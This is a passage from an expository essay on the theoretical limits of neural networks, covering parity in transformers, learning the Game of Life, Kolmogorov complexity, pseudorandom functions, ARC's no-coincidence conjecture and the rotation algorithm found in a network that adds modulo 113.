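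The same pairs of numbers show why. If δ is positive, however small, some network fits all the labels. If δ is exactly 0, no network of that layout does, and the best outputs are quite different. An algorithm has to stop after reading finitely many digits of δ. If these are all zeros, it can't tell whether δ is exactly 0, so any answer it gives is badly wrong for one of the two cases.

This depends on the data being real numbers. In an ordinary digital image, each value is a whole number from 0 to 255, so two values are either equal or at least 1 apart. An algorithm does exist for exact data like this. Alfred Tarski proved that a mechanical procedure can decide whether any statement about real numbers built from addition, multiplication and comparison is true, and "some weights in this layout bring the squared error below 0.01" is such a statement. The procedure is far too slow for networks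 of useful size. Finding the weights with the lowest training error is also NP-hard, so no polynomial-time method always succeeds unless P equals NP. Bastounis and colleagues defend their assumption by arguing that computers round numbers as they calculate, which has much the same effect as reading the data inexactly.

Colbrook, Antun and Hansen (2021), in *Can stable and accurate neural networks be computed?*, found that the accuracy required can determine whether an algorithm can find a neural network that exists. For some well-behaved problems in scientific computing, excellent networks provably exist, but no algorithm can compute one correct to, say, four digits with probability above 1/2. An algorithm can compute one correct to three digits, but there is no upper limit on the training data it may need. For two digits, a small, fixed number of examples is enough.

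*Computability of Optimizers* (Lee, Boche and Kutyniok, 2023) proves that for some training problems, an algorithm can compute the lowest achievable error, but no algorithm can compute, even roughly, the weights that achieve it. This happens when a tiny change in the data causes a large change in the best weights. Other weights can do nearly as well, which limits the result's practical importance for anyone who just wants a working network.

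### Parity

The parity of a string of bits is 1 if the string has an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. A program can compute it by reading the string and flipping one stored bit at every 1. A network with n hidden neurons can compute it for strings of a fixed length n. In 1986, David Rumelhart and colleagues showed that a network could also learn the task from random starting weights.

Parity is harder for transformers, the networks behind today's language models. In each layer of a transformer, every position in the input takes a weighted average of information from other positions, which is called attention, and then passes the result through a small ordinary network. *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (2019) proved that a simplified transformer, whose attention picks out single positions, can't compute parity for strings of every length. Chiang and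 Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, then showed that ordinary attention can, by working out the weights of a two-layer transformer by hand:

1. Every position averages over the whole string, which gives k/n, where k is the number of ones and n is the length.
2. Position number i compares k/n with i/n. Only position k finds a match, and it is marked.
3. The second layer takes two more averages, one weighted towards odd positions and one towards even positions, and subtracts. The result is positive if the marked position is odd and negative if it is even.

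The transformer whose weights Chiang and Cholak set by hand to compute parity was right on every string they tried, at lengths of up to 1,000. They then trained transformers with the same number of layers and the same positional encoding, starting from random weights. None learned parity under any settings they tried.

One weight shows why their solution is so hard to reach. It multiplies k/n and has to equal 1. If it is 1.002, the mark for a string with 500 ones lands at position 501, and the answer is wrong. At 1.004 the mark moves to 502 and the answer is right again. The error therefore rises and falls many times as the weight approaches 1, so its slope doesn't indicate which way the weight should move.

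Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, proved that any transformer for parity is fragile in this way. They used average sensitivity, the number of input bits that would each change the answer if flipped on its own, averaged over all inputs. For a string of n bits, parity has an average sensitivity of n, because flipping any bit changes the answer. The figure is about √n for a majority vote and 1 for copying the first bit. Because attention averages over n positions, flipping one bit usually moves the average by only about 1/n, and the transformer has to magnify this change into a different answer. Layer normalisation, which rescales a list of numbers to a standard spread, can do this, but longer strings require more magnification, and small random changes to the weights usually ruin it.

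Suppose a transformer outputs +1 or −1 and computes parity correctly at every length. Hahn and Rofin showed that an arbitrarily small random change to its weights changes the output on long strings by about 1 or more in mean square, which is as large an error as always answering 0. The correct weights are therefore isolated, in what researchers call a sharp minimum.

Hahn and Rofin also trained transformers on strings of 4 to 30 bits, ten times for each length and function, and measured how much small random changes to the weights altered the output. The effect grew steadily with length for parity. It was orders of magnitude smaller for majority, the first bit and the mean, and hardly grew. Some of these transformers learned parity, including 39 at a length of 25 bits, so training can find a solution at a sharp minimum when strings are short. The theorem describes the neighbourhood of a solution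 when strings are very long, and Hahn and Rofin acknowledge that it does not model the course of training.

The theory also explains why intermediate steps help. If the transformer writes down the running parity after each bit, each new parity depends only on the previous one and the next bit, so no step is sensitive to more than two bits. With these steps, the loss minimum stayed flat for strings of around 300 bits. Language models that write out their reasoning before answering can benefit in the same way.

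More recent work has narrowed down which transformers can compute parity. Chiang and Cholak's version uses the length of the whole string at each position. *A completely uniform transformer for parity* (2025) describes a three-layer transformer without this requirement. In *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*, Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026) built a four-layer version with ordinary attention and no layer normalisation, which also works if each position can attend only to earlier ones, as in most language models. They also proved that a one-layer transformer cannot compute parity, because its average sensitivity on strings of length n grows barely faster than √n, while parity's is n.

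The four-layer transformer outputs whichever answer scores higher, however narrow the margin, so it does not need the magnification. It makes computing parity seem less unusual for realistic transformers, but it was constructed by hand and gives no reason to think that training would find it.

### The Game of Life

John Conway's Game of Life is played on a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. At each step, a cell with exactly three live neighbours among the eight around it becomes or stays alive, a cell with exactly two keeps its state, and every other cell is dead. Springer and Kenyon (2020), in *It's Hard For Neural Networks to Learn the Game of Life*, wrote down a network of 25 weights that computes one step. If N is the number of live neighbours and C is 1 for a live cell and 0 for a dead one, the network computes

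A = ReLU(N + C/10 − 3) and B = ReLU(N + C − 2),

and then ReLU(B − 10A). This comes to 1 if the cell will be alive and 0 if not. For a live cell with three neighbours, A is 0.1 and B is 2, which gives 1. With four neighbours, A is 1.1 and B is 3, so B − 10A is negative and the result is 0.

Springer and Kenyon trained 64 networks of exactly this layout, each on a million random boards. Only three (4.7%) learned the rule. With three times as many filters (the units that produce values like A and B), more than half succeeded. To predict two steps ahead, networks needed four times the minimum number of filters before more than half succeeded. For three or more steps, even 24 times the minimum was not enough.

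Success depended heavily on the starting weights. When Springer and Kenyon reversed the sign of one starting weight from a successful run, about 20% of the new runs failed. The smallest network's success rate rose to 14% when each cell on the board was alive with probability 0.35, probably because such boards contain more of the cases that decide whether a cell lives. In *Data-Centric Approach to Constrained Machine Learning* (2024), no minimal network learned three or more steps. The paper also reports that genetic algorithms and other search methods that do not use gradients behave similarly to gradient descent.

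Six years later, Ahmed and Davis (2026), in *It's Much Easier for Neural Networks to Learn Game of Life Dynamics*, showed that minimal networks learn the rule far more often with several other activation functions than with ReLU. They kept the minimal layout and changed only the operation that the neurons apply:

| Activation function | Trainable weights | Runs that learned the rule |
|---|---|---|
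| ReLU | 25 | 0 of 16 |
| Leaky ReLU (a gentle slope below zero) | 25 | 25% |
| SiLU (a smooth relative of ReLU with a dip) | 25 | 94% |
| Square | 25 | 94% |
| Quadratic with adjustable coefficients | 34 | 128 of 128 |

The result for ReLU is compatible with Springer and Kenyon's, since a method that works 4.7% of the time will fail 16 times in a row almost half the time.

Squaring suits this rule because a cell should live when it has a middling number of neighbours and die when it has fewer or more. As its input increases, a square falls and then rises, whereas ReLU never falls. With squaring, one filter is enough, since (N + C/2 − 3)² is at most 1/4 for every cell that will be alive and at least 1 for every other cell. Springer and Kenyon had shown that small ReLU networks seldom learn Life, which is a much narrower finding than that small networks of any kind seldom learn it.

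*Learnability of the Boolean Innerproduct in Deep Neural Networks* reports that the smallest network that computes the Boolean inner product exactly was hard to train. Adding a few neurons made training easier, and a layer designed to suit the input made the extra neurons unnecessary.

### Good subnetworks in random networks

Larger networks may perform better because they contain more small networks. According to the lottery ticket hypothesis, which Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin proposed in 2018, a large, randomly initialised network contains a few small subnetworks whose starting weights happen to be favourable, and these subnetworks do most of the learning. Researchers can often delete 90% of a trained network's weights with little loss of accuracy.

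In 2020 Eran Malach and colleagues proved that, for every target network of moderate size, a large enough random network contains a subnetwork that gives nearly the same outputs. Deleting the random network's other connections leaves this subnetwork, without any training.

Later proofs the same year needed much smaller random networks, and they approximated each target weight with a sum of random numbers. Suppose the target network has a weight of 0.4372, and the random network has twenty random numbers between −1 and 1 in its place. These numbers have about a million subsets, and at least one subset almost certainly adds up to within 0.0001 of 0.4372. Deleting the other numbers leaves a good substitute for the weight. Each extra number doubles the number of subsets, so the quantity of random numbers needed for each weight grows only with the logarithm of the required accuracy.

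A computer can quickly try a million subsets to match a given target weight, but anyone who has all the target weights already has the network. Without them, the search is over all possible subnetworks, and a network with just 1,000 connections has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of them. A fast method that always found a good subnetwork could also quickly learn any small network from examples, which most theorists think is impossible.

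In practice, researchers can often find a good subnetwork, but the search takes about as much computation as ordinary training. Vivek Ramanujan and colleagues found one in 2020 by giving every connection a score, adjusting the scores by gradient descent and keeping the connections that scored highest. In a large image network whose random weights never changed, they found a subnetwork as accurate as a smaller standard network trained in the usual way.

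### How much a better starting point can do

Parity is also the clearest example of a task that is easy to learn, but not by gradient descent. Suppose someone secretly chooses some positions in an n-bit string and labels random strings by the parity of the bits in those positions. Slightly more than n examples are enough to identify the positions, because each example gives a linear equation modulo 2, and a computer can solve such equations quickly.

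Gradient descent gets almost no useful information from the same examples. A guess with 49 of the 50 secret positions and no others agrees with the labels on exactly half of all strings, the same as a guess with none, so being nearly right does not reduce the error. Abbe and Sandon proved in 2018 that with very slight random noise, gradient descent on a network of polynomial size needs more than polynomially many steps to do better than chance. To illustrate this, they trained a network to tell whether a 13 × 13 grid had an odd or even number of black squares. It learned all 1,000 training images but did no better than guessing on new ones.

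Yet Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, proved that a small change in the method removes the obstacle. If some algorithm can learn a kind of task in polynomial time from polynomially many examples, then a network of polynomial size, with carefully chosen starting weights, can learn it almost as accurately by stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights after each example. The designer doesn't need to know which function the network will have to learn (for secret parities, the secret positions). The theorem holds even with moderate noise, but it fails if each update averages over a large batch of examples.

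The starting weights make the network simulate the other learning algorithm, and the updates feed the examples into the simulation. So somebody has to supply a good learning algorithm, which for secret parities is one that solves linear equations. The theorem doesn't show that training works from the random starting weights people normally use. It does rule out any general claim that neural networks trained by gradient descent can't learn some efficiently learnable task. Such a claim has to specify the starting weights, the batches or the noise.

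### Writing weights instead of training them

By 2026, AI systems could also write weights directly. *Infinity Machine* (2026) describes an AI agent that designed a transformer with only five parameters to add 10-digit numbers. The agent worked from the rules of the task alone, in a single run that took eight minutes and cost $1.05. The transformer passed all 10,010 test additions, a tiny sample of the roughly 10²⁰ possible sums. But its five parameters and readable design should make it much easier to prove correct than an ordinary trained network.

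*Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (2026) includes a two-block transformer, written without training, that finds the smallest prime factor of any number from 2 to 99,999. The first block assembles the number from its digits. It has one neuron for each of the 65 primes up to 316, and each neuron fires if its prime divides the number. A firing neuron suppresses the neurons for larger primes. If none fires, the number is prime, and the second block copies it to the output.

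In image recognition the reverse is true, and training finds networks that nobody knows how to write. Trained networks have exceeded 99% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories. Claude Opus 5.5, a language model from Anthropic, wrote the weights for networks that classify these images from raw pixels, and those networks were 21% to 28% accurate, compared with 10% for guessing. *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers* (2026), which reports the experiment, suggests that this is because a weight on a single pixel has no meaning that a writer could name.

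## Whether a short description can be found or ruled out

Claude Opus 5.5 could not write accurate weights for an image classifier, but that doesn't show that every accurate classifier needs a huge set of numbers. A three-page program that nobody has thought of might classify the photographs in CIFAR-10 just as well. Producing the program would prove that it exists, but it is less clear how anyone could rule it out.

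### The shortest program

The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x and stops. Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin arrived at the idea independently in the 1960s. Switching programming languages changes K(x) by at most a fixed number of bits, because a program in one language can run in another with an interpreter added, and the interpreter has the same length for every string.

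A behaviour with finitely many inputs can be treated as a string, because one can write its outputs in a row. For addition modulo 113, this line of Python prints all 12,769 outputs:

`[print((a+b)%113) for a in range(113) for b in range(113)]`

It has 58 characters, or 464 bits at eight bits each, so the complexity of the table in Python is at most 464 bits.

Very few strings can be shortened much, because there are too few short programs to produce them all, as with the scrambled addition tables in the first section. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻ᶜ programs with under n − c bits, so fewer than one string in 2ᶜ has a program more than c bits shorter than itself. If someone tosses a coin a million times and writes down the results as bits, the chance that some program more than 20 bits shorter prints them is less than one in a million.

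No program can compute K(x) for every x. Suppose a 100,000-bit program could. With a few more lines, it could go through all strings in order, compute the complexity of each, and print the first one whose complexity is above a million bits. The extended program would be only slightly longer than 100,000 bits, yet it would print a string that no program of up to a million bits can print. The same contradiction arises if the original program is longer, because raising the threshold from a million bits to a billion adds only a few digits to the extended program.

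One can still approach K(x) from above by running all programs side by side, as in Levin's search, and noting the length of each one that prints x. The shortest length found so far eventually reaches K(x), but there is no general way to tell when it has, since a shorter program that is still running might print x later.

### Chaitin's theorem

There is no general method for proving that a string has no short program, and in the early 1970s Chaitin showed that mathematicians can almost never prove it for a particular string either.

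Take a formal system such as ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, and choose a length L. Now consider a program that does the following:

1. It goes through all possible proofs in the system, shortest first.
2. It stops at the first proof of a statement of the form "K(x) is greater than L", whatever the string x is.
3. It prints x.

This program contains a proof checker and the number L, which takes only about log₂ L bits to write, so if L is large enough, the whole program is shorter than L bits. If it ever stopped, it would print a string that, according to the proof it had just found, no program that short can print. So if the system proves only true statements, the program never stops. This means the system can't prove that any particular string has complexity greater than L, although all but finitely many strings do. The system can therefore prove only finitely many strings to be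 incompressible, because proving that a string of more than L bits is incompressible would prove that its complexity is greater than L.

For ZFC, L is not very large. Stefan O'Rear designed a Turing machine (a minimal model of a computer) with 748 states that searches the theorems of ZFC for a contradiction. Its instructions take about 18,000 bits, so L is probably a few tens of thousands of bits, which is a few thousand characters, or a page or two of code.

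Someone who claims that a ten-page program reproduces a trained model's behaviour exactly can prove it by showing the program, at least where there are few enough inputs to check. If no such program exists, nobody can prove that from ZFC. People can be nearly certain that a table filled in by coin tosses has no short program, but only because they know how the table was made. A table of unknown origin may have a short program even if an ordinary file compressor cannot shorten it. For example, such a compressor cannot shorten the first billion binary digits of π, but a program of a few hundred characters prints them.

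### What a time limit changes

Chaitin's argument depends on programs being allowed to run for any length of time. If running time is limited, one can in principle prove that no program up to a given length prints the string, by running every such program for the allowed number of steps. The obstacle is then the amount of computation, since there are about 2⁴⁶⁵ programs of up to 464 bits.

Complexity theorists usually study this question for circuits. The *minimum circuit size problem* is to decide, given the complete truth table of a Boolean function and a number s, whether some circuit with at most s gates computes the function. A proposed circuit is easy to check. For a function of 20 bits, running a 100-gate circuit on every input takes about 100 million gate operations, which a computer can do in under a second. But finding a circuit by trying them all could mean checking nearly 2¹⁷⁸⁰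 of them.

The problem is in NP, and theorists have tried for decades to find out whether it is as hard as every other problem in NP. In 2022 Shuichi Hirahara proved that it is when some entries of the table may be blank, but the question was still open for complete tables. The version with blanks is closer to machine learning, because training data also give the right output for only some inputs. Hirahara's theorem implies that no efficient method can always determine the size of the smallest circuit that fits the data, unless every problem in NP can be solved by an efficient randomized method.

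### A short program behind a random-looking table

Under an assumption that most theorists accept, cryptography provides an example of a short program that people can't find, which results about the hardest cases don't provide.

A *pseudorandom function* is a family of functions, one for each secret key. Anyone with a key can compute its function quickly. Without the key, no efficient method can distinguish the function from one whose outputs were chosen at random, even if the method can look up the output for any input.

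Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali showed in 1984 how to build such a family from a pseudorandom generator, a procedure that stretches, say, 256 random bits into 512 bits that look random. The function starts with a 256-bit key as its current string and reads the input one bit at a time. For each bit, it runs the generator on the current string and keeps the left half of the result if the bit is 0, or the right half if it is 1. The output is the first bit of the final string. Anyone who could tell the function's table of outputs from coin tosses could adapt their method to tell the generator's output from coin tosses.

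With 40-bit inputs, the table has about 1.1 trillion entries and fills 137 gigabytes. The program that produces it is the generator, which might be a page of public code, plus a 256-bit key. A few hundred entries are almost certainly enough to determine the key, because each one rules out about half of the remaining candidates. But there are about 10⁷⁷ possible keys, and if the assumption is right, no method can find the correct one fast enough to be useful.

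Searching for a small program other than the key would not help. By Shannon's counting argument, almost every table of this size needs more than ten billion gates, so a method that found small circuits for pseudorandom tables would also distinguish them from random ones. So would an efficient algorithm for the minimum circuit size problem, or a trained model that predicted unseen entries noticeably better than chance. Solving linear equations worked on the secret parities in the previous section, where gradient descent failed, but every efficient method of learning from examples fails on a pseudorandom function.

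This argument's conclusion depends on the existence of pseudorandom functions, but the argument is instructive even if we don't know whether they exist. If P equalled NP, an algorithm could find the key quickly, because a proposed key is easy to check. So a proof that pseudorandom functions exist would also prove that P does not equal NP.

Pseudorandom functions also make it hard to prove that small circuits do not exist. In 1994 Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich observed that most known proofs of this kind rely on some property of tables that meets three conditions:

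- No function with small circuits has the property.
- A sizeable fraction of all functions have it.
- A program can check for it in time polynomial in the length of the table.

They called such proofs *natural*. The property used in a natural proof would distinguish pseudorandom functions from random ones, because a random function's table would have it fairly often and the table of a pseudorandom function, which a small circuit computes, never would. If some pseudorandom functions can withstand an attacker who has time to read the whole table, no natural proof can show that a function needs circuits larger than every polynomial. A proof that uses a peculiarity of one function may still succeed, since the property it relies on can be rare.

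### Models that nobody designed to hide anything

A pseudorandom function needs a key that someone chooses at random and keeps secret, but nobody builds such a key into the data from which a model learns to translate.

Training is an efficient search, so a behaviour it has learned can't be as hard to learn as a pseudorandom function. A model trained on a pseudorandom function would fail on new inputs. Web text contains encrypted passages, but a model that can't predict them hasn't learned that behaviour. Training has found *some* program for translation, so cryptography gives no reason to doubt that efficient methods can find one.

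It is harder to say whether anyone could find a much shorter program for the same behaviour. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) point out in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* that cryptography can obfuscate an AI model's inner workings, so no efficient method can uncover the structure of every possible model. This worst-case result relies on deliberately constructed models and doesn't show that gradient descent ever produces one by accident. Ordinary training seems unlikely to hide a simple procedure as thoroughly as a cryptographer could, but no theorem rules it out, and a procedure can be hard to find even if nobody hid it.

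### The no-coincidence conjecture

Almost no random setting of a network's weights gives a low error, so when a network does have a low error, it is natural to expect some reason for it in the weights. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety, believe that there is always a reason. They start from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's principle that apparently outrageous coincidences in mathematics happen for a reason. If 11% of the digits of π were threes, for example, mathematicians would expect someone to be able to explain why, even if nobody could prove it.

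The Alignment Research Center (ARC) formulated a precise version in 2023, and Eric Neyman published it in 2025 in *A computational no-coincidence principle*. It concerns reversible circuits, whose gates never map two different inputs to the same output, so one can always run the computation backwards. The circuit C maps 3n bits to 3n bits, and it has property P if no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros.

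For a circuit that behaves like a random shuffling of all the strings, this would be an extraordinary piece of luck. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros, and each has a chance of about 2⁻ⁿ of producing an output that does too. The chance that none does is

(1 − 2⁻ⁿ) to the power 2²ⁿ, or about e to the power −2ⁿ.

For n = 20, the chance of having the property by luck is about 2 to the power −1,500,000. In Neyman's suggested definition, a random circuit has n² layers, each with n gates that act on three bits. For n = 20 that allows fewer than 2 to the power 232,000 circuits, so we would not expect any of them to have the property by luck. But a circuit that flips every bit has it for a structural reason that is easy to point out, since flipping turns n final zeros into n final ones.

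The *computational no-coincidence conjecture* is that something similar is true of every circuit with the property. More precisely, there is a polynomial-time program V, called the verifier, that receives a circuit and a string of advice and either accepts or rejects. It meets two conditions:

- For every circuit that has the property P, some advice of length polynomial in the size of the circuit makes V accept.
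- For 99% of random reversible circuits, no advice makes V accept.

The advice serves as an explanation, but it need not be a proof. Suppose a circuit leaves its first n bits alone and scrambles the other 2n with no visible pattern. The same calculation gives the circuit about a 37% chance of having the property. V must accept every such circuit that has the property, so Neyman concludes that advice identifying the untouched bits should be enough, even though V will then also accept some circuits that lack the property.

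This tolerance for error is essential. Given any logical formula with n variables, one can build a circuit that leaves its 3n input bits unchanged if the first n bits satisfy the formula and flips the last n bits if they don't. The circuit has the property P exactly when nothing satisfies the formula. If V had to reject every circuit without the property, every unsatisfiable formula would have a short proof of this that V could check. NP would then equal coNP, the class of problems in which a "no" answer has a short proof. Most theorists think the two classes differ, and ARC's researchers agree in the discussion of *A computational no-coincidence principle*. They expect their conjecture to hold because V only has to detect that a circuit is not typical.

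### An explanation that exists but may be out of reach

According to the conjecture, the advice exists and V can check it quickly. The conjecture does not guarantee that anyone can find the advice, and trying every string of polynomial length would take exponential time.

*Steelmanning heuristic arguments*, by a former ARC intern, raises the possibility that a circuit has a surprising property for a reason nobody can guess without a secret key. Such a circuit need not be a counterexample, because whoever built it could give the key and the construction method as advice, which would usually be short. But everyone else would have a circuit with a short explanation that they could not feasibly find.

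The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) acknowledges this problem for a related idea, the *matching sampling principle*. The principle is that every network has an explanation, no larger than the network up to a constant factor, from which an algorithm can estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as sampling does in the same time. The algorithm must work from the network's structure, without assuming that untested inputs resemble tested ones. For example, suppose a catastrophic output requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Estimating how often it occurs by running the network on random inputs takes around 10¹⁸ runs. Someone who knows the conditions can estimate the probability of each separately, with about three million runs in total, and multiply the results.

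Knowing that an explanation exists is of little use if nobody can find it, so ARC also proposes a "train and explain" version. In this version, every training algorithm has a matching algorithm that builds the explanation alongside the network and takes at most a constant factor longer than training. This also largely avoids the problem of secret keys, because the explaining algorithm receives the same random choices as the training algorithm, including any randomly chosen key.

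David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC until January 2025, doubts that anyone can build such an algorithm. His *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* gives the example of a model that has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity causes both. An algorithm that looked for the best explanation might rediscover Newton's theory, which the model doesn't use, and never reach the parts of the model that matter for safety. A researcher who has since returned to ARC replied in 2026 that the explanation no longer has to include every detail, only the structure that training created, and that the estimating algorithm handles unstructured details by spending more time on them. The explanation of a network with a trillion parameters would itself have roughly a trillion parameters. ARC does not expect people to understand it, so even complete success would not establish the readability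 claim.

### Reasons for and against the conjecture

The calculation above is the main argument for the conjecture. If luck can't explain why a circuit has the property, its structure must. This makes it very plausible that every such circuit has *some* special structure, but less plausible that a short string can always describe that structure in a way that a single fast verifier can use.

ARC's researchers also looked at small reversible circuits with the property and found that the reason they had it was immediately obvious. They accept that this doesn't settle the question for large circuits, which have more room for complicated reasons.

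ARC has a proof in a simpler setting. Suppose there are three groups of 10,000 points, and each pair from different groups is joined with probability 1/100. The graph has about a million triangles on average, and far more than ten million would be an outrageous coincidence. ARC proved that, for large enough graphs, short advice can always reveal the structure behind such an excess to a verifier without time to count the triangles, and that this verifier rejects almost all random graphs whatever advice it gets. Dmitry Vaintrob and Aryan Bhatt extended this to larger polygons and to permanents. ARC concluded that these settings were too simple to be a serious test.

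Many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false, according to ARC. One critic in the discussion argued that most mathematical truths have no explanation shorter than checking them. ARC replied that unexplained truths are to be expected when there are many chances for them to occur. If something happens 1% of the time, it should happen in about ten of 1,024 cases, and none of the ten needs a special reason. Property P, however, is too unlikely to occur by luck even once among all the circuits. This answers the objection about ordinary unexplained truths, but a circuit could still have property P for a reason that takes exponentially many bits to state.

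It may be impossible to settle the matter by proof. Neyman thinks that the conjecture, if true, probably can't be proved from ZFC, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has the property by luck. A claim can be overwhelmingly likely and still unprovable, as with the complexity of a string of coin tosses. One commenter argued that the conjecture also can't be refuted by exhibiting a family of circuits and proving that they all have the property, because that proof could itself serve as the advice. But ARC pointed out that a nonconstructive refutation would avoid this problem by showing that every verifier fails on some circuit, without identifying the circuit.

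The choice of 99% doesn't seem to matter much. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) shows that, under a plausible extra assumption, the conjecture implies stronger versions of itself.

### From circuits to neural networks

Dunbar and Aaronson proposed a version for neural networks. They showed that very wide networks with random weights give nearly independent outputs on different inputs if the activation function averages to zero, as tanh (an S-shaped curve through zero) does and ReLU doesn't. Such networks can therefore replace random circuits. In their version, the surprising property is that none of the 2ⁿ inputs made up of 1s and −1s gives an output whose n numbers are all negative.

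As stated, this property is too common for a verifier to accept every network that has it and still reject 99% of random networks. Each of the 2ⁿ inputs gives n negative numbers with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so on average one input does, and about 37% of random networks should have no such input. Requiring instead that the first half of the numbers are never all negative would solve the problem, because a random network would then be expected to have about 2 to the power n/2 inputs that violate the requirement.

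Dunbar and Aaronson take no position on whether their version is true. In their view, if the original conjecture is true, that is evidence that rare behaviours leave detectable structure in a model, and if it is false, that is evidence that inscrutable circuits can be common. The second inference seems too strong, because the conjecture covers every circuit with the property and would be false even if each verifier failed on only a few very unusual ones. We still wouldn't know whether training ever produces such circuits. The first inference also has a gap, because people without the right advice may be unable to detect structure that a verifier can check with it.

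The no-coincidence conjecture still appears to be open in December 2026. ARC had already stopped working on it directly when Neyman published it, and has since concentrated on matching sampling. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, Winer (2026) describes an algorithm that estimates the average output of certain random networks more efficiently than sampling. But he admits that ARC has no clear definition of the "mechanistic" reasoning that its principle requires.

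ARC had hoped to replace that word with a purely formal condition. The squared error of sampling falls like 1/m after m samples, so its sum over all m grows without limit. ARC conjectured that some mechanistic estimator always does slightly better, so that its squared errors add up to a finite total. AI systems could then have searched for estimators that met this condition. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, December 4, 2026) reports that an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample, which Hilton and colleagues verified with the proof checker Lean. It refutes a version of the conjecture that counts only how often an estimator consults its input, and makes the main version very likely false. The counterexample does not affect the matching sampling principle, and Hilton and colleagues consider it only slight evidence against that principle.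 But it removes one way of specifying what kind of explanation a search algorithm should look for.

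## Readable algorithms in trained models: what has been found and what has not

Researchers have analysed some trained networks and written down a procedure that a person can follow, but nobody has proved that trained networks in general have short explanations. The most complete example is the network for addition modulo 113. Language models also do sums, but explanations of how they do it account for less of their behaviour, and researchers disagree about which is right.

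### Addition as rotation

Nanda and colleagues found that their network places the numbers from 0 to 112 around a circle, like the hours on a clock face, and represents each number by the cosine and sine of its angle. It adds two numbers by adding their angles, so a sum above 112 wraps round.

The network uses five circles, which differ in the spacing of the numbers. On a circle with frequency k, each number is k/113 of a full turn further round than the one before. The number a therefore has the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113. The five frequencies are 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. For each of them, the procedure has three steps:

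1. Look up the cosines and sines of wa and wb in a table that the network learned during training.
2. Combine them to get the cosine and sine of the sum:
   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)
   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)
3. Compare the sum with every possible answer c from 0 to 112:
   cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

The network adds up the five results for each c and answers with the c that has the highest total. For the right answer, the angle in the third step is a whole number of turns on every circle, so all five cosines are 1.

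For example, when the inputs are 57 and 90, the number 57 is at an angle of 22.3° on the circle with frequency 14, because 14 × 57 = 798 and 798/113 is seven full turns plus 7/113 of another. In the same way, 90 is at 54.2°. The second step gives a cosine of 0.542 − 0.308 = 0.234 and a sine of 0.972, which correspond to 76.5°, the angle of 34, which is the correct sum modulo 113.

One circle is not enough to single out 34, because 26 and 42 are only 3.2° away from it on this circle and score 0.998 in the third step. On the circle with frequency 35, they are almost opposite 34 and score −0.990. If all five circles count equally, 34 has a total of 5, and the next highest totals are about 2.6, for 18 and 50.

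### How well the procedure fits the network

Nanda and colleagues first looked for waves in the weights. Any table of 113 entries is a mixture of waves with up to 56 frequencies, and a table with no particular structure would contain all 56. The network's table of input numbers contained only six in significant amounts, and the later layers used five of those. The weights that turn the activity of the last 512 neurons into scores for the 113 answers were almost entirely a mixture of cosines and sines at these five frequencies, with a remainder of less than 0.55% of their size.

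They then changed the network to test whether it depended on the procedure. Simple formulas in a single frequency fitted 433 of the 512 neurons well. Replacing those neurons with the formulas raised the test loss by only 3% and did not change the accuracy. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output raised the loss considerably, while keeping only those five reduced the loss by 70%.

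The formula in the third step accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's scores. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the network's scores with the formula's, the test loss fell from 0.00000024 to 0.000000047. This slight improvement suggests that most of the remaining 5% was noise rather than another method.

Knowing the procedure also let researchers see when it formed. For the first 1,400 passes, the network only memorised the training pairs, and removing the five frequencies made no difference. Over the next 8,000 passes, it relied on them more and more, but its accuracy on other pairs stayed low. For a time, therefore, the network contained a general method that nobody could have detected by testing its answers. Accuracy rose only when weight decay, which pushes weights towards zero throughout training, had removed most of the memorised answers.

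Rotation also appears in another type of network. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same trigonometric identities in an image generator that takes pictures of numbers as input and produces a picture of the sum.

### A change of design

A small change in a network's design can lead it to learn a different procedure. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add modulo 59. Networks with ordinary attention learned the rotation procedure, which the researchers call the Clock, while networks whose attention always gave both numbers the same weight learned another, called the Pizza.

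The Pizza also places the numbers on a circle, but then it takes the midpoint of the two being added. On an ordinary clock face, 11 + 2 and 6 + 7 both come to 1. The midpoint of 11 and 2 is in the direction 15° clockwise from the top, and the midpoint of 6 and 7 is in the opposite direction, at 195°. The midpoints of all pairs that add up to 1 are on the same line through the centre, and each possible answer has its own line. The network can therefore identify the answer from the midpoint's line, as if the face were cut into thin slices.

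The Clock multiplies coordinates of one number by coordinates of the other, which ordinary attention makes possible. The Pizza has to ignore which side of the centre the midpoint is on, so it needs only absolute values, which ReLU neurons can easily compute. When Zhong and colleagues gradually changed the attention from fixed to ordinary, the trained networks switched from Pizza to Clock quite abruptly.

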